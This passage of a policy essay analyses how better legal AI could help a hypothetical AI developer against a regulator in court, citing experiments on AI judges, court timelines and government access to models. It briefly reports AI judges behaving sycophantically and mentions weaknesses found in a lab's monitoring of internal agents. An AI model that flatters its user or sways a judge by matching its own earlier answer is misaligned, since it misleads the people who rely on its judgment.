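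The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released about 18 months apart. The narrowest was usually between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out within two months of each other. An 18-month lead therefore seems to give an advocate a large advantage before an AI judge, while a two-month lead may give hardly any. But these models differ in more than age, and the experiment had too few advocates to isolate the effect of age.

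### When an AI judge can't tell good arguments from bad

Some AI judges give stronger advocates little advantage because they can't reliably recognise a good argument. The stronger advocate gained the least before GPT-5 nano, which makes it look the most independent judge in the table by the main measure. But when Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and arguments reversed, GPT-5 nano changed its answer 58 percent of the time, which is no more consistent than tossing a coin. A small model from Mistral chose whichever side came second in 65 percent of these trials.

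The large closed models changed their answers in 11 to 18 percent of trials when the order of the arguments was reversed. Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8 to 15 percent of cases, a range that includes its 11 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time, so the order of the arguments probably explains most of its 18 percent.

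In another test, each model first decided a case without any arguments. The researchers then gave it GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result and nothing from the other side. The large closed models changed their decisions 7 to 19 percent of the time, and the large open-weight models changed theirs 74 to 93 percent of the time. This matters because courts sometimes hear from only one side, for example when a party asks for an emergency order or a defendant never responds.

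Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55 percent of the time when the conversation included its own earlier answer, compared with 11 percent when it saw only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A clerk who wants a steady opinion from such a model would do better to give it both briefs in a new conversation than to argue with an answer it has already given.

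### What made the arguments persuasive

A better advocate might raise a point its opponent missed, which could help the judge reach a better decision. It might also present the same arguments more attractively, which helps only the client. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that the legal content mattered, but they could not measure how much.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of itself, and only one copy had seen the real lawyers' arguments. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but its win rates ranged only from 51 to 68 percent, and just one result was statistically significant. The models acting as judges were also usually harder to persuade on Irish cases than on American ones, though the difference was significant for only 13 of the 40 combinations of judge and type of argument. Their knowledge of Irish law is probably weaker, so a judge moved purely by style should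 have been at least as easy to persuade on Irish cases.

Showing every advocate the real lawyers' arguments narrowed the gap between advocates for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a significant amount. If content explained most of the gap, this should have closed much of it. GPT-5.1 may choose its points better, present them better, or both. It made the wording of the law its main argument in 35 percent of its submissions, compared with 14 percent for GPT-4o, which relied more on the law's purpose. Arguments based on the wording won more often, but this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the wording is against them.

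The researchers also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges apparently responded to something the graduates did not consider important. A brief that impresses an AI judge may therefore impress a human judge less, so we can't assume the experiment's win rates would hold in human courts.

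### How much this could matter in a real case

The experiment deliberately used hard cases. Suttle and Lillis expect a competent judge to find the right answer when the law is clear, regardless of who argues the case, so their results overstate the effect of advocacy across a court's whole caseload. But Corvane's dispute with the Model Safety Office could well be a hard case, because the statute is new and there are few precedents. The experiment was also simpler than a real appeal. The judges read two short arguments and a summary of the facts, could not look up the law, and never saw one side answer the other.

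A lead in legal AI gives a larger advantage when the AI judge is easier to persuade. If the cases had been evenly balanced, the results for GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o would mean that, in the contest model, the DeepSeek judge without reasoning was a little over twice as responsive as the GPT-5.1 judge. The benefit would go to whichever side had the better model, whether that was Corvane or the government.

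The effect shrinks when a human makes the decision. Suppose that in an evenly balanced case the judge follows the AI's view a quarter of the time and otherwise ignores who argued better. An advocate who persuades the AI 90 percent of the time would then win 60 percent of such cases. With a less persuadable AI, which the same advocate persuades 72 percent of the time, the figure would be 55.5 percent. The court's choice of model would therefore change the advocate's chances by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 18 points if the judge always followed the AI.

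An advocate who knows which model a court uses can practise on it. Corvane could test a thousand versions of its brief on that model and file the one that wins most often, which it can't do with a human judge. Suttle and Lillis did not try this, but they found differences between models that an advocate could exploit. Judges based on Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, chose the side that made more arguments 55 to 59 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the side that made fewer arguments 55 to 57 percent of the time. The agency could do the same as Corvane if it had access to the model and could afford the computing. A court could make this harder for both sides by using several models.

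Good tools can also make a judge rely less on the parties. If both briefs overlook a relevant statute, a clerk with a system like STARA might find it within an hour. Corvane would then gain less from being the only litigant able to search the whole code. AI in chambers could reduce or increase a legal edge, depending on whether the court uses it to find law for itself or to judge which brief is better.

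### Rules, precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had already tested on 31 federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, while the human judges did the opposite. Prompting did not make GPT-4o behave more like a human judge.

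Posner and Saran report that on the later choice-of-law test, the judges applied the right state's law only 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5 made no errors. This time the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, so we can't conclude that sympathy generally sways them.

Posner has doubts about such strict rule-following partly because human judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o also behaved like law students who had taken the same test. Posner and Saran reasoned that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

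Posner and Saran changed the facts and the law, whereas Suttle and Lillis changed the advocate. Their results are compatible, because a model can ignore a defendant's sad story and still respond to a well-made argument about the text of a statute. If models do behave this way, a litigant before an AI judge should put its effort into text and precedent, which are also what legal AI handles best. These experiments didn't compare how much human and AI judges respond to better advocacy, so it's still unclear which are easier to persuade.

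AI may start deciding disputes in private arbitration before it does so in court. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a lecture in which Posner discussed one such platform, developed by the American Arbitration Association. With no human making the decision, how easily the AI is persuaded would directly affect the outcome. Posner also warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be what drove its decision. A losing party might therefore be unable to tell from the written ruling that its opponent's style had made the difference.

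### When the developer is also a litigant

A frontier developer could also supply the AI that a judge uses in the developer's own case. Suppose a judge preparing for the hearing on the sixty-day rule asks Corvane's chatbot which of the agency's arguments is weakest. Corvane may then have a record of that question, which the agency does not have. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company with a case before a court should not be able to use a judge's prompt history to revise its litigation strategy. Even a few such questions could be more useful to Corvane than a model's prediction of what the judge will ask.

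The company could also give judges a different product from everyone else's. Ho and Martin compare this with Uber, which identified the officials who regulated it and showed them a fake version of its app, with "phantom cars" that never arrived. If a case concerned dangerous behaviour in Corvane's model, a judge who tried the model might see a version without that behaviour. Ho and Martin cite no case of an AI developer doing this to a court or exploiting a judge's prompts. Both would carry serious legal risks, but a court would struggle to detect either from the outside.

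A developer can influence a court without meaning to. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit has argued that language models might help judges work out the ordinary meaning of words. In one insurance case he asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", although the answer did not decide the case. In one experiment, models did about as well as judges at predicting what most people think a phrase means. Other researchers have found that models' answers are very sensitive to the prompt's wording. The answers also depend on the developer's undisclosed choices about training. Ho and Martin give the example of ChatGPT's overuse of "delve", which reflected the vocabulary of the Nigerian and Kenyan workers who produced much of its later training data.

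The survey suggests that this dependence is still limited, since few judges use AI every week. But judges who avoid chatbots may still rely on the developers, because legal research products often run on their models. Dependence on one company is especially awkward in a case about AI, because the few companies able to supply the best models are also the likely parties.

### Options for the courts

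Ho and Martin consider five ways for courts to handle AI, the simplest of which is a ban. A ban makes sense for a court without secure systems or training because it reduces the immediate risk of errors and leaks, and California lets individual courts adopt one. But judges and clerks can still use AI on their personal phones, and even an ordinary Google search now returns AI summaries. Litigants will also keep using AI, and a judge with no experience of it will struggle to spot the weaknesses in their work. A ban protects a court from a slanted or easily persuaded tool, so it would limit one source of a legal edge, but it would also leave judges more reliant on what the parties tell them.

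Courts could instead let each judge choose which AI tools to use. This allows quick experiments, and a judge who works only with public documents and opts out of having their data used for training avoids some of the confidentiality risk. But the company may still keep the judge's prompts to check for abuse, and it can change its terms later. This option gives a developer the best chance of learning what a judge is thinking.

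Relying on Westlaw and LexisNexis is the easiest path for courts, because judges already trust them and they have huge collections of legal material. But on the unemployment insurance questions, their tools did worse than even standard systems that search for sources before answering. A court that uses only these tools may also fall behind a litigant with a frontier agent, since new abilities have tended to reach general-purpose models first.

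A court that ran its own model, as South Korea plans to, would have the most control over its data, and no outside company would see a judge's prompts. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts could manage this, because they are short of technical staff and still struggle with document management. A court running its own model would also have to use an open-weight one, because the frontier developers do not release their models' weights. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, the large open-weight models were easier to persuade than the large closed ones, so a court might depend less on developers but be more easily swayed by skilled advocates. Those models date from 2025, and newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3 appear to be narrowing the gap with closed models in general performance.

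Ho and Martin prefer a test environment run by the judiciary. Judges and clerks could put the same question to models from several companies, inspect the sources and steps behind each answer, and compare the results with ordinary research. At first they would use only public records. Contracts would forbid companies to keep the prompts or train on them, restrict company staff's access, and require notice of important changes to a model. The courts would negotiate as one buyer and try to stop companies from treating judicial users differently.

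Stanford already has a similar system for nearly 40,000 students and staff. One or two full-time engineers run it with some part-time help, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, so the federal courts should be able to afford one. Weak bargaining power might be an obstacle, because even a contract for the whole judiciary could be smaller than a mid-sized company's. A contract also can't guarantee that a developer will behave honestly. But a judge who asked three companies' models the same question would have a good chance of noticing if one gave a slanted answer about a case involving its developer.

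## What AI government lawyers have and how far behind it is

The advantage of better legal AI cancels out only if the government's lawyers get tools as good as their opponent's, and three delays make this harder. Suppose Corvane finishes training a model in January and gives it to its own lawyers at once. It releases the model to the public in May, the Model Safety Office buys access in July, and the office's lawyers have learned to use it well by October. Corvane's lead is then nine months, made up of a four-month release gap, a two-month purchase gap and a three-month skills gap. If Corvane's lawyers also need three months to learn the model, the lead falls to six.

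### What developers hold back

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely, and people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If a company did that, its release gap would grow by a month every month.

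Mills gives no figure in months, but a rough guess is possible. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If "far more powerful" means ahead by a year of progress at the earlier pace, the release gap is now about six months, and if it means half that much progress, the gap is about three. The phrase comes from anonymous insiders, so the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

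Outside evaluators have seen more of AI companies' internal systems than the public has. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also spent three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators could warn a government that the release gap is large, to the extent the company lets them publish their findings, but they can't give the government's lawyers access to the unreleased models.

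None of the uses that Mills describes is legal work. They show that a developer could give its lawyers a better model than anyone else has, but not that any developer has done so. It would also be hard to find out. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires lawyers to disclose when they use generative AI in a filing, but one defence team there disclosed only that it had used "a generative artificial intelligence tool", which could mean a free chatbot or a secret frontier model.

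### What governments have bought

Parts of the US government have had Anthropic's models very early. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and have had Claude Gov, a version for national security users, since March 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company. It announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, and the court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it by around the middle of that month, which put the purchase gap for those two agencies close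 to zero.

However, a government can also lose access to an AI model suddenly. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, during the dispute that led the Pentagon to remove Claude. Within about a week, three agencies that write regulations (the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Health and Human Services) had moved to cut Claude off, and a fourth, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had refused to authorise it. Because the top AI companies' models are so close in capability, an agency that already had a rival's best model lost at most a few months of progress, but one that had relied on Claude alone had to start again with another supplier.

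An agency writing a rule has good reason to want such a model. The 18-minute docket search used a model that anyone could buy. If the Model Safety Office ran a more thorough search before issuing its sixty-day rule, it could find and answer the objections that Corvane would otherwise raise in court.

If Corvane did sue, the Justice Department would normally defend the agency. FedScoop reports that the department's 2025 inventory lists 315 uses of AI, up 31 percent in a year. Two years earlier, the department had reported only four. Part of that jump probably reflects fuller reporting, because the White House budget office issued new guidance on these inventories in 2024, according to the department's *AI Inventory*.

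The total is also a poor measure of lawyers' use of AI. Only 188 of the uses are active, according to MeriTalk. Law enforcement accounts for about 62 percent of those, and administration and IT for another 23 percent. That leaves fewer than 30 for everything else, although the department may count some litigation tools under law enforcement. One addition is Everlaw, a service that lawyers use to search and review documents. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ Everlaw Platform* (2026) was approved in January. But giving every lawyer one good research agent would matter more than adding a hundred minor entries to the inventory.

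In November 2026 the department also created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The task force might help bring the government's case against Corvane, but coordinating cases doesn't equip the lawyers who argue them.

China's national legal AI and South Korea's planned sentencing model are both for courts, so neither shows what AI government lawyers can use. A ministry in either country that wanted the best American model would have to buy it on the American company's terms.

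### How well government lawyers use AI

On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department's internal ethics office disclosed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI. One had used AI to draft a court filing that contained invented quotations and had then misled the court about it. The office found that the lawyer did this "knowingly and intentionally", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg Law. The other had uploaded documents to a public AI program, breaching department rules and a protective order. The office called this "reckless". Both cases went to the department's Professional Misconduct Review Unit, which can recommend action to state bars, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).

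The invented quotations appear to match a case in North Carolina, where a government lawyer was defending a military health plan's refusal to cover certain drugs. The plaintiff, a retired Air Force colonel who had also worked for the service as a civilian lawyer, spotted the quotations in December 2025, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*. This was more than two years after *Mata*. The government's lawyer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. In July 2026, fake cases turned up in another Justice Department filing, in an immigration detention matter, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026).

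These few failures don't show that government lawyers use AI worse than Corvane's lawyers would. The department has thousands of lawyers, and lawyers at large private firms have made the same mistakes. But the lawyer who uploaded documents to a public tool may have had no approved tool that could do the job, or may just have found the public one easier. If the approved tools are worse than the public ones, government lawyers who use only approved tools will fall behind, and some others will leak documents by uploading them to public tools.

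People may also ignore a tool available to them. The August 2025 agreement covered the judiciary, but only one judge in the December 2025 survey had tried Claude. The survey did not include government lawyers, who may have adopted Claude faster.

Government lawyers have also tried to turn an opponent's use of AI against them. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Texas prosecution over illegal voting in which the defence disclosed that AI had helped write parts of its briefs. The prosecutors ran several of the briefs through Pangram, a service that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and filed the results with the court. Although the results were mixed, the prosecutors still argued that the defence was using AI to produce frivolous motions, and told the judge they had been trying to limit the effort they spent answering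 them. Judge Mark Pittman then criticised the defence for "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless arguments". Two of the defence lawyers told Koebler that they had turned to AI partly because of a health emergency.

The prosecutors faced a version of the tactic of winning by raising the other side's costs. They did not need better AI to counter it, because the judge also had a low opinion of the motions. Relying on the judge would work less well against a frontier developer that filed good motions. A detector can at most show who wrote an argument, and Corvane's argument that the sixty-day rule exceeds the statute would be just as strong if AI had written every word.

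The table gives an estimate for each gap. Each describes the government's delay alone, so any delay on the developer's side reduces the lead.

| Gap | Estimate | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Release: from a finished model to a public one | 3 to 6 months | Weak, because it depends on what insiders meant by "far more powerful" |
| Purchase: from a public model to one the government has | Near zero to a few months | Fairly firm for security agencies in spring 2026, weak for government litigators |
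| Skills: from having a model to using it well | Near zero to more than a year | A guess from individual cases, with no survey of government lawyers behind it |

A well-run government legal office might therefore be three to six months behind a developer that gives its lawyers unreleased models, while a badly run one might be more than 18 months behind. If the developer's lawyers use only public models, the well-run office may not be behind at all.

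### Why the same delay can mean a growing gap

A lead in months measures time, but what matters in court is the difference in ability. If progress is steady, the two are related simply:

difference in ability = pace of progress × lead in months

Suppose the best models gain one point a month on some scale of ability. A government whose models are six months behind is then six points behind. If the pace doubles and stays there, the gap will grow to twelve points over the next six months, even though the delay is still six months. To keep the gap at six points, the government would have to cut its delay to three months.

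METR's estimate suggests something like this is happening. METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The table applies these figures to a six-month delay and assumes the faster pace lasts at least that long.

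| Pace compared with the earlier period | Difference in ability after a six-month delay, in months of earlier progress | Delay that would keep the old difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 6 | 6 months |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 8.4 | 4.3 months |
| 1.9 (Anthropic) | 11.4 | 3.2 months |
| 2.8 (top of the range for Anthropic) | 16.8 | 2.1 months |

METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 besides Anthropic pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

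The pace could also keep rising. METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current speed-up comes from AI helping Anthropic's researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, sets out what this implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capabilities depend on computing power and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Growth in computing power has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.

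Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If better models speed up research further, the pace will rise again. At four times the old pace, a six-month delay would put a government as far behind as a 24-month delay would have before.

These figures are uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Cotra's calculation also relies on a simple economic model and informal reports from staff. But even the low figure of 1.4 would matter to a government whose buying process is no faster than before.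 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

It is less clear how much of this progress carries over to law. METR measured well-specified tasks with clear answers, but there is no definitive answer to check a brief against. Some legal tasks also have a point beyond which a better model doesn't help, though persuasion has no obvious one. For example, once the agency's model can find every relevant provision in the U.S. Code, Corvane's better model has no advantage at that task.

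The experiment with AI judges gives a rough sense of scale. The widest gap in it was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, and the 18 months between those models fall almost entirely within METR's earlier period. If skill in legal argument rose with the benchmarks, a gap that size would now open in about nine and a half months at Anthropic's pace, or about 13 months at the pace for all developers. A government that bought public models promptly and used them well would still be behind by less than that, but one that took another six months to buy and learn them might not be.

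### How a government could catch up

The government can buy the same public models as everyone else, which can nearly eliminate the purchase gap and costs little compared with a major lawsuit. An agency facing an AI developer in court might hesitate to prepare its case on that developer's model, since the developer might learn its strategy. The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic shows a way around this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the prompts that defence staff typed into Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after supplying it. A legal office could ask for the same terms.

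The government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would keep its files away from every developer. This would add to its delay, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best public ones. That estimate is loose because the lag depends on the task. Many of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, which would make them an awkward choice for American government lawyers.

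Hiring outside lawyers would help more with the skills gap. A firm that uses legal AI every day could bring the agency trained people and tested tools within weeks. But the firms that know frontier developers best may already represent one, and conflict-of-interest rules would then usually keep them out of the case. Outside firms would also use public models, so the release gap would remain.

The government needs a developer's cooperation, or a way to force it, to close the release gap. Anthropic voluntarily gave officials early access to Mythos for cybersecurity work, where the company and the government wanted the same thing. Corvane would have no such reason to help the lawyers defending the sixty-day rule. A rival might lend the government an unreleased model for an antitrust case against Corvane, but probably not for this case, because the rule would delay the rival's models too.

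The US government has threatened to compel an AI company at least once. In a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that his department might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its usage restrictions. The act gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The department was already using Claude, so the threat did not test whether the law covers a model that a company has never released. It would also be harder to argue that national defence requires giving such a model to lawyers for a regulatory case. Corvane would almost certainly challenge such an order, and the government would have to win that case while Corvane still had the better model.

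## Whether a lead of months can be turned into lasting legal gains

Suppose Corvane's lawyers have AI that is six months ahead of the Model Safety Office's. Six months is the upper end of the estimated lag for a well-run government office. What the lawyers can gain from this lead depends first on how long courts take, and most hard-fought lawsuits last several times that long.

### How long cases take

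A six-month lead would cover less than a fifth of the median wait for a federal civil trial. In the year to June 2026, civil cases that went to trial took a median of 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). The median was 66.4 months in the District of Columbia, where many challenges to federal agencies begin. Across all federal civil cases, the median time from filing to end was 6.9 months, but that figure is a poor guide to contested cases because many cases end early when the parties settle or the defendant never responds.

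U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases* (2025) reports a median of 15.9 months for cases that reached pretrial proceedings but ended without a trial. For cases that ended at trial, the median was 36.9 months in Northern California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, and 19.3 months in Eastern Virginia. Only 1,462 of 355,243 cases ended at trial.

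The national median for all civil cases fell from 22.5 months to 6.9 in a single year, more likely because of a mass lawsuit over earplugs in northern Florida than because AI sped up the courts. The lawsuit was the largest in history, according to CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*. The court there closed about 148,000 cases in the year to September 2025, with a median age of 47.7 months, and the national figure dropped once most of them were closed.

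The median appeal takes 9.9 months from notice of appeal to decision, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The median has stayed between 9.7 and 9.9 months since 2021, while lawyers were taking up AI. It ranges from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit to 15.9 in the Second, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026). Adding the medians for trial and appeal gives roughly 44 months, more than seven times Corvane's lead.

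### A two-year case and a six-month lead

Suppose Corvane's challenge to the sixty-day rule has to start in a district court. The judge decides it without a trial after 14 months, and the appeal takes another 10. Corvane gets its better model on the day it sues, and the agency's lawyers catch up six months later.

| Month | What happens | Who has the better AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corvane files its complaint and asks for a preliminary injunction | Corvane |
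| 1 | The agency opposes the injunction | Corvane |
| 2 | The judge rules on the injunction, and the agency moves to dismiss the case | Corvane |
| 3 | Corvane opposes the motion to dismiss | Corvane |
| 7 | The judge lets the case continue | Neither |
| 9–10 | Both sides file summary judgment briefs | Neither |
| 14 | The judge rules, and the loser appeals | Neither |
| 15–20 | Both sides file appeal briefs | Neither |
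| 24 | The appeals court decides | Neither |

The agency has caught up before either side files the briefs that decide the case, and it can use its new model to look for weaknesses in everything Corvane filed earlier. Some of the agency's own early mistakes would still hurt it, because a party can't easily withdraw a concession and appeals courts usually refuse to hear arguments that nobody made in the trial court. But the agency can add missing arguments to its summary judgment briefs in month nine.

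The injunction is the exception. If Corvane wins it in month two and the appeals court leaves it in place, Corvane can release models without the sixty-day wait for the next 22 months, even if it later loses the case. Anthropic also sought emergency orders in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The example assumes that the lead closes. If Corvane stays six months ahead for the whole two years, it will have the better model for every brief, and the courts' slowness will not help the agency.

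The value of a lead also depends on when it falls in a case. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the median time for briefing was 6.7 months in 2025, according to Mondaq's *9th Cir. 2025 Annual Report*. A six-month lead that began on the day of the appeal would therefore cover most of the briefs. A litigant with many cases will always have some at the briefing stage. If it starts one two-year case each month and every case goes to appeal, six cases will reach their summary judgment briefs and another six will reach their appeal briefs in any six-month period. The US government has far more cases than Corvane, so a six-month lead might be worth more to the government.

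### Why faster lawyers don't make cases faster

Litigators interviewed for *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (Karp, 2026) said AI can build a timeline from a thousand documents in far less time than the several weeks a junior lawyer would need. But deadlines, witnesses and judges' calendars have not changed, and the patent litigator Adam Shartzer said that "cases continue to move on the schedule the court sets."

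The median appeal in the Ninth Circuit took 11.9 months, and briefing took up more than half of that. If both sides wrote their briefs instantly, an appeal might take about five months. But the rules give each side a set time to respond, and a party that benefits from delay will use all of it. Corvane can file its brief on the first day and still have to wait for the agency's.

A lead of months can end before a court rules on even one motion. At the end of March 2026, 9,593 motions in the federal trial courts had been waiting more than six months for a ruling, according to U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* (2026). Curl and colleagues expect that if AI greatly increases the volume of legal work, judges will either take longer to decide or hand more of the work to assistants.

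### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

That flood may have begun with people who represent themselves. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For about twenty years, roughly 11 percent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, with 41,490 such cases, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings, reports a similar rise for plaintiffs.

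The growth continued into 2026 in at least some courts. On 3 December, The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reported that a senior magistrate judge expected the court's civil caseload to double in 2026. He attributed the increase to immigration petitions as well as AI-assisted lawsuits.

AI probably explains much of the national rise. Shah and Levy ran a random sample of complaints through an AI detector, which flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The rise was concentrated in cases that depend on a simple written account, such as civil rights complaints, while patent and securities cases rose little. However, everyone got access to the tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not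 Courtroom Success* that economic hardship could also drive people to sue, noting that filings by people without lawyers rose after the 2008 recession. But that rise was nearly 13 percent over six years, while the 2025 count was 79 percent above its earlier average.

These cases are not yet taking longer. Shah and Levy found that courts resolved about the same share of them within six months as before the pandemic, and the mix of outcomes hardly changed. But the cases now involve more work. By mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers had 38 percent more docket entries in their first six months than before ChatGPT, and cases with lawyers on both sides had 23 percent more. A docket entry is any filing, order or scheduled event, so each one takes up some of the court's time.

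Rising caseloads may later cause delays in the federal courts. New federal cases, including criminal ones, rose 18.8 percent in the year to June 2026, and pending cases rose by about 60,000 to 573,133. Congress sets the number of permanent trial judgeships, which has stayed at 677 since at least 2021.

In the two-year example, longer delays would give the agency more time to catch up before the main briefs. But they would also help whoever won the early ruling. If Corvane has its injunction, every extra month is another month without the rule. The flood of new lawsuits could also weaken the agency directly. Shah and Levy warn that many of them are against the federal government, which can't easily add lawyers to answer them.

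### Five ways to keep what a lead wins

The table compares five ways in which a short lead could still bring Corvane a lasting gain.

| Route | How fast the leader can win it | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment | About 7 months for a typical case, 3 years or more with a trial | An appeals court or, rarely, the trial judge | An appeal, or proof of fraud or important new evidence, usually within a year |
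| Precedent | About 10 months from the notice of appeal | The full appeals court, the Supreme Court or Congress | A rehearing, a contrary ruling or a new statute |
| Settlement or long contract | Days to months | The other party or a court | Renegotiation, a termination clause, or a claim of fraud or gross unfairness |
| Statute or regulation that the leader drafted | Months to years | The legislature, the agency or a court | Amendment, repeal, or a ruling that narrows or strikes down the text |
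| Loophole | As soon as the leader finds and uses it | The legislature, the agency or a court | Amendment, or a ruling that the trick never worked |

A final judgment is well protected against better AI, because a losing party can't reopen a case just by finding a better argument later. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order federal courts to reopen final judgments. But a judgment settles only one dispute. Corvane would keep any damages it won, but if it won an order blocking the sixty-day rule because the statute doesn't authorise the rule, Congress could authorise it in a new statute and the agency could reissue it.

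A precedent also governs later cases, and it is hard to overturn. A three-judge panel of a federal appeals court generally can't overrule an earlier panel, so the loser has to ask the full court or the Supreme Court. In the Ninth Circuit in 2025, judges voted on only 30 of 730 requests for rehearing by a larger panel, and granted 11. A request to rehear a major ruling against the federal government would have a better chance than average, because courts treat disagreements over important questions as a reason to rehear a case.

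Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, courts have also stopped accepting an agency's reading of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable, so an agency that loses on what a statute means will usually need Congress to change the law. But Corvane's precedent would bind the lower courts in only one region. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, 97 disagreements between federal appeals courts arose or deepened in 2025 and were still unresolved when the report was published in July 2026.

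Contracts are much faster because most don't need a judge's approval. Curl and colleagues describe how lawyers try to "outfox" each other over what they disclose in negotiations and how they word the contract. If one side misunderstands a term, it may not find out until the two sides are in court years later. A ten-year contract that Corvane negotiates during its lead could therefore outlast the lead by nine and a half years.

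The other side can protect itself, though. A party that knows its AI is behind can refuse to sign, wait, ask for a shorter contract or insist on renegotiating after a year. A court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract, but judges rarely do this for large organisations with their own lawyers. The US government is better protected because its purchasing contracts usually let it cancel for its own convenience and pay only for work already done and the costs of stopping. Corvane would find it easier to lock in a small supplier than a federal agency.

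### Loopholes and AI

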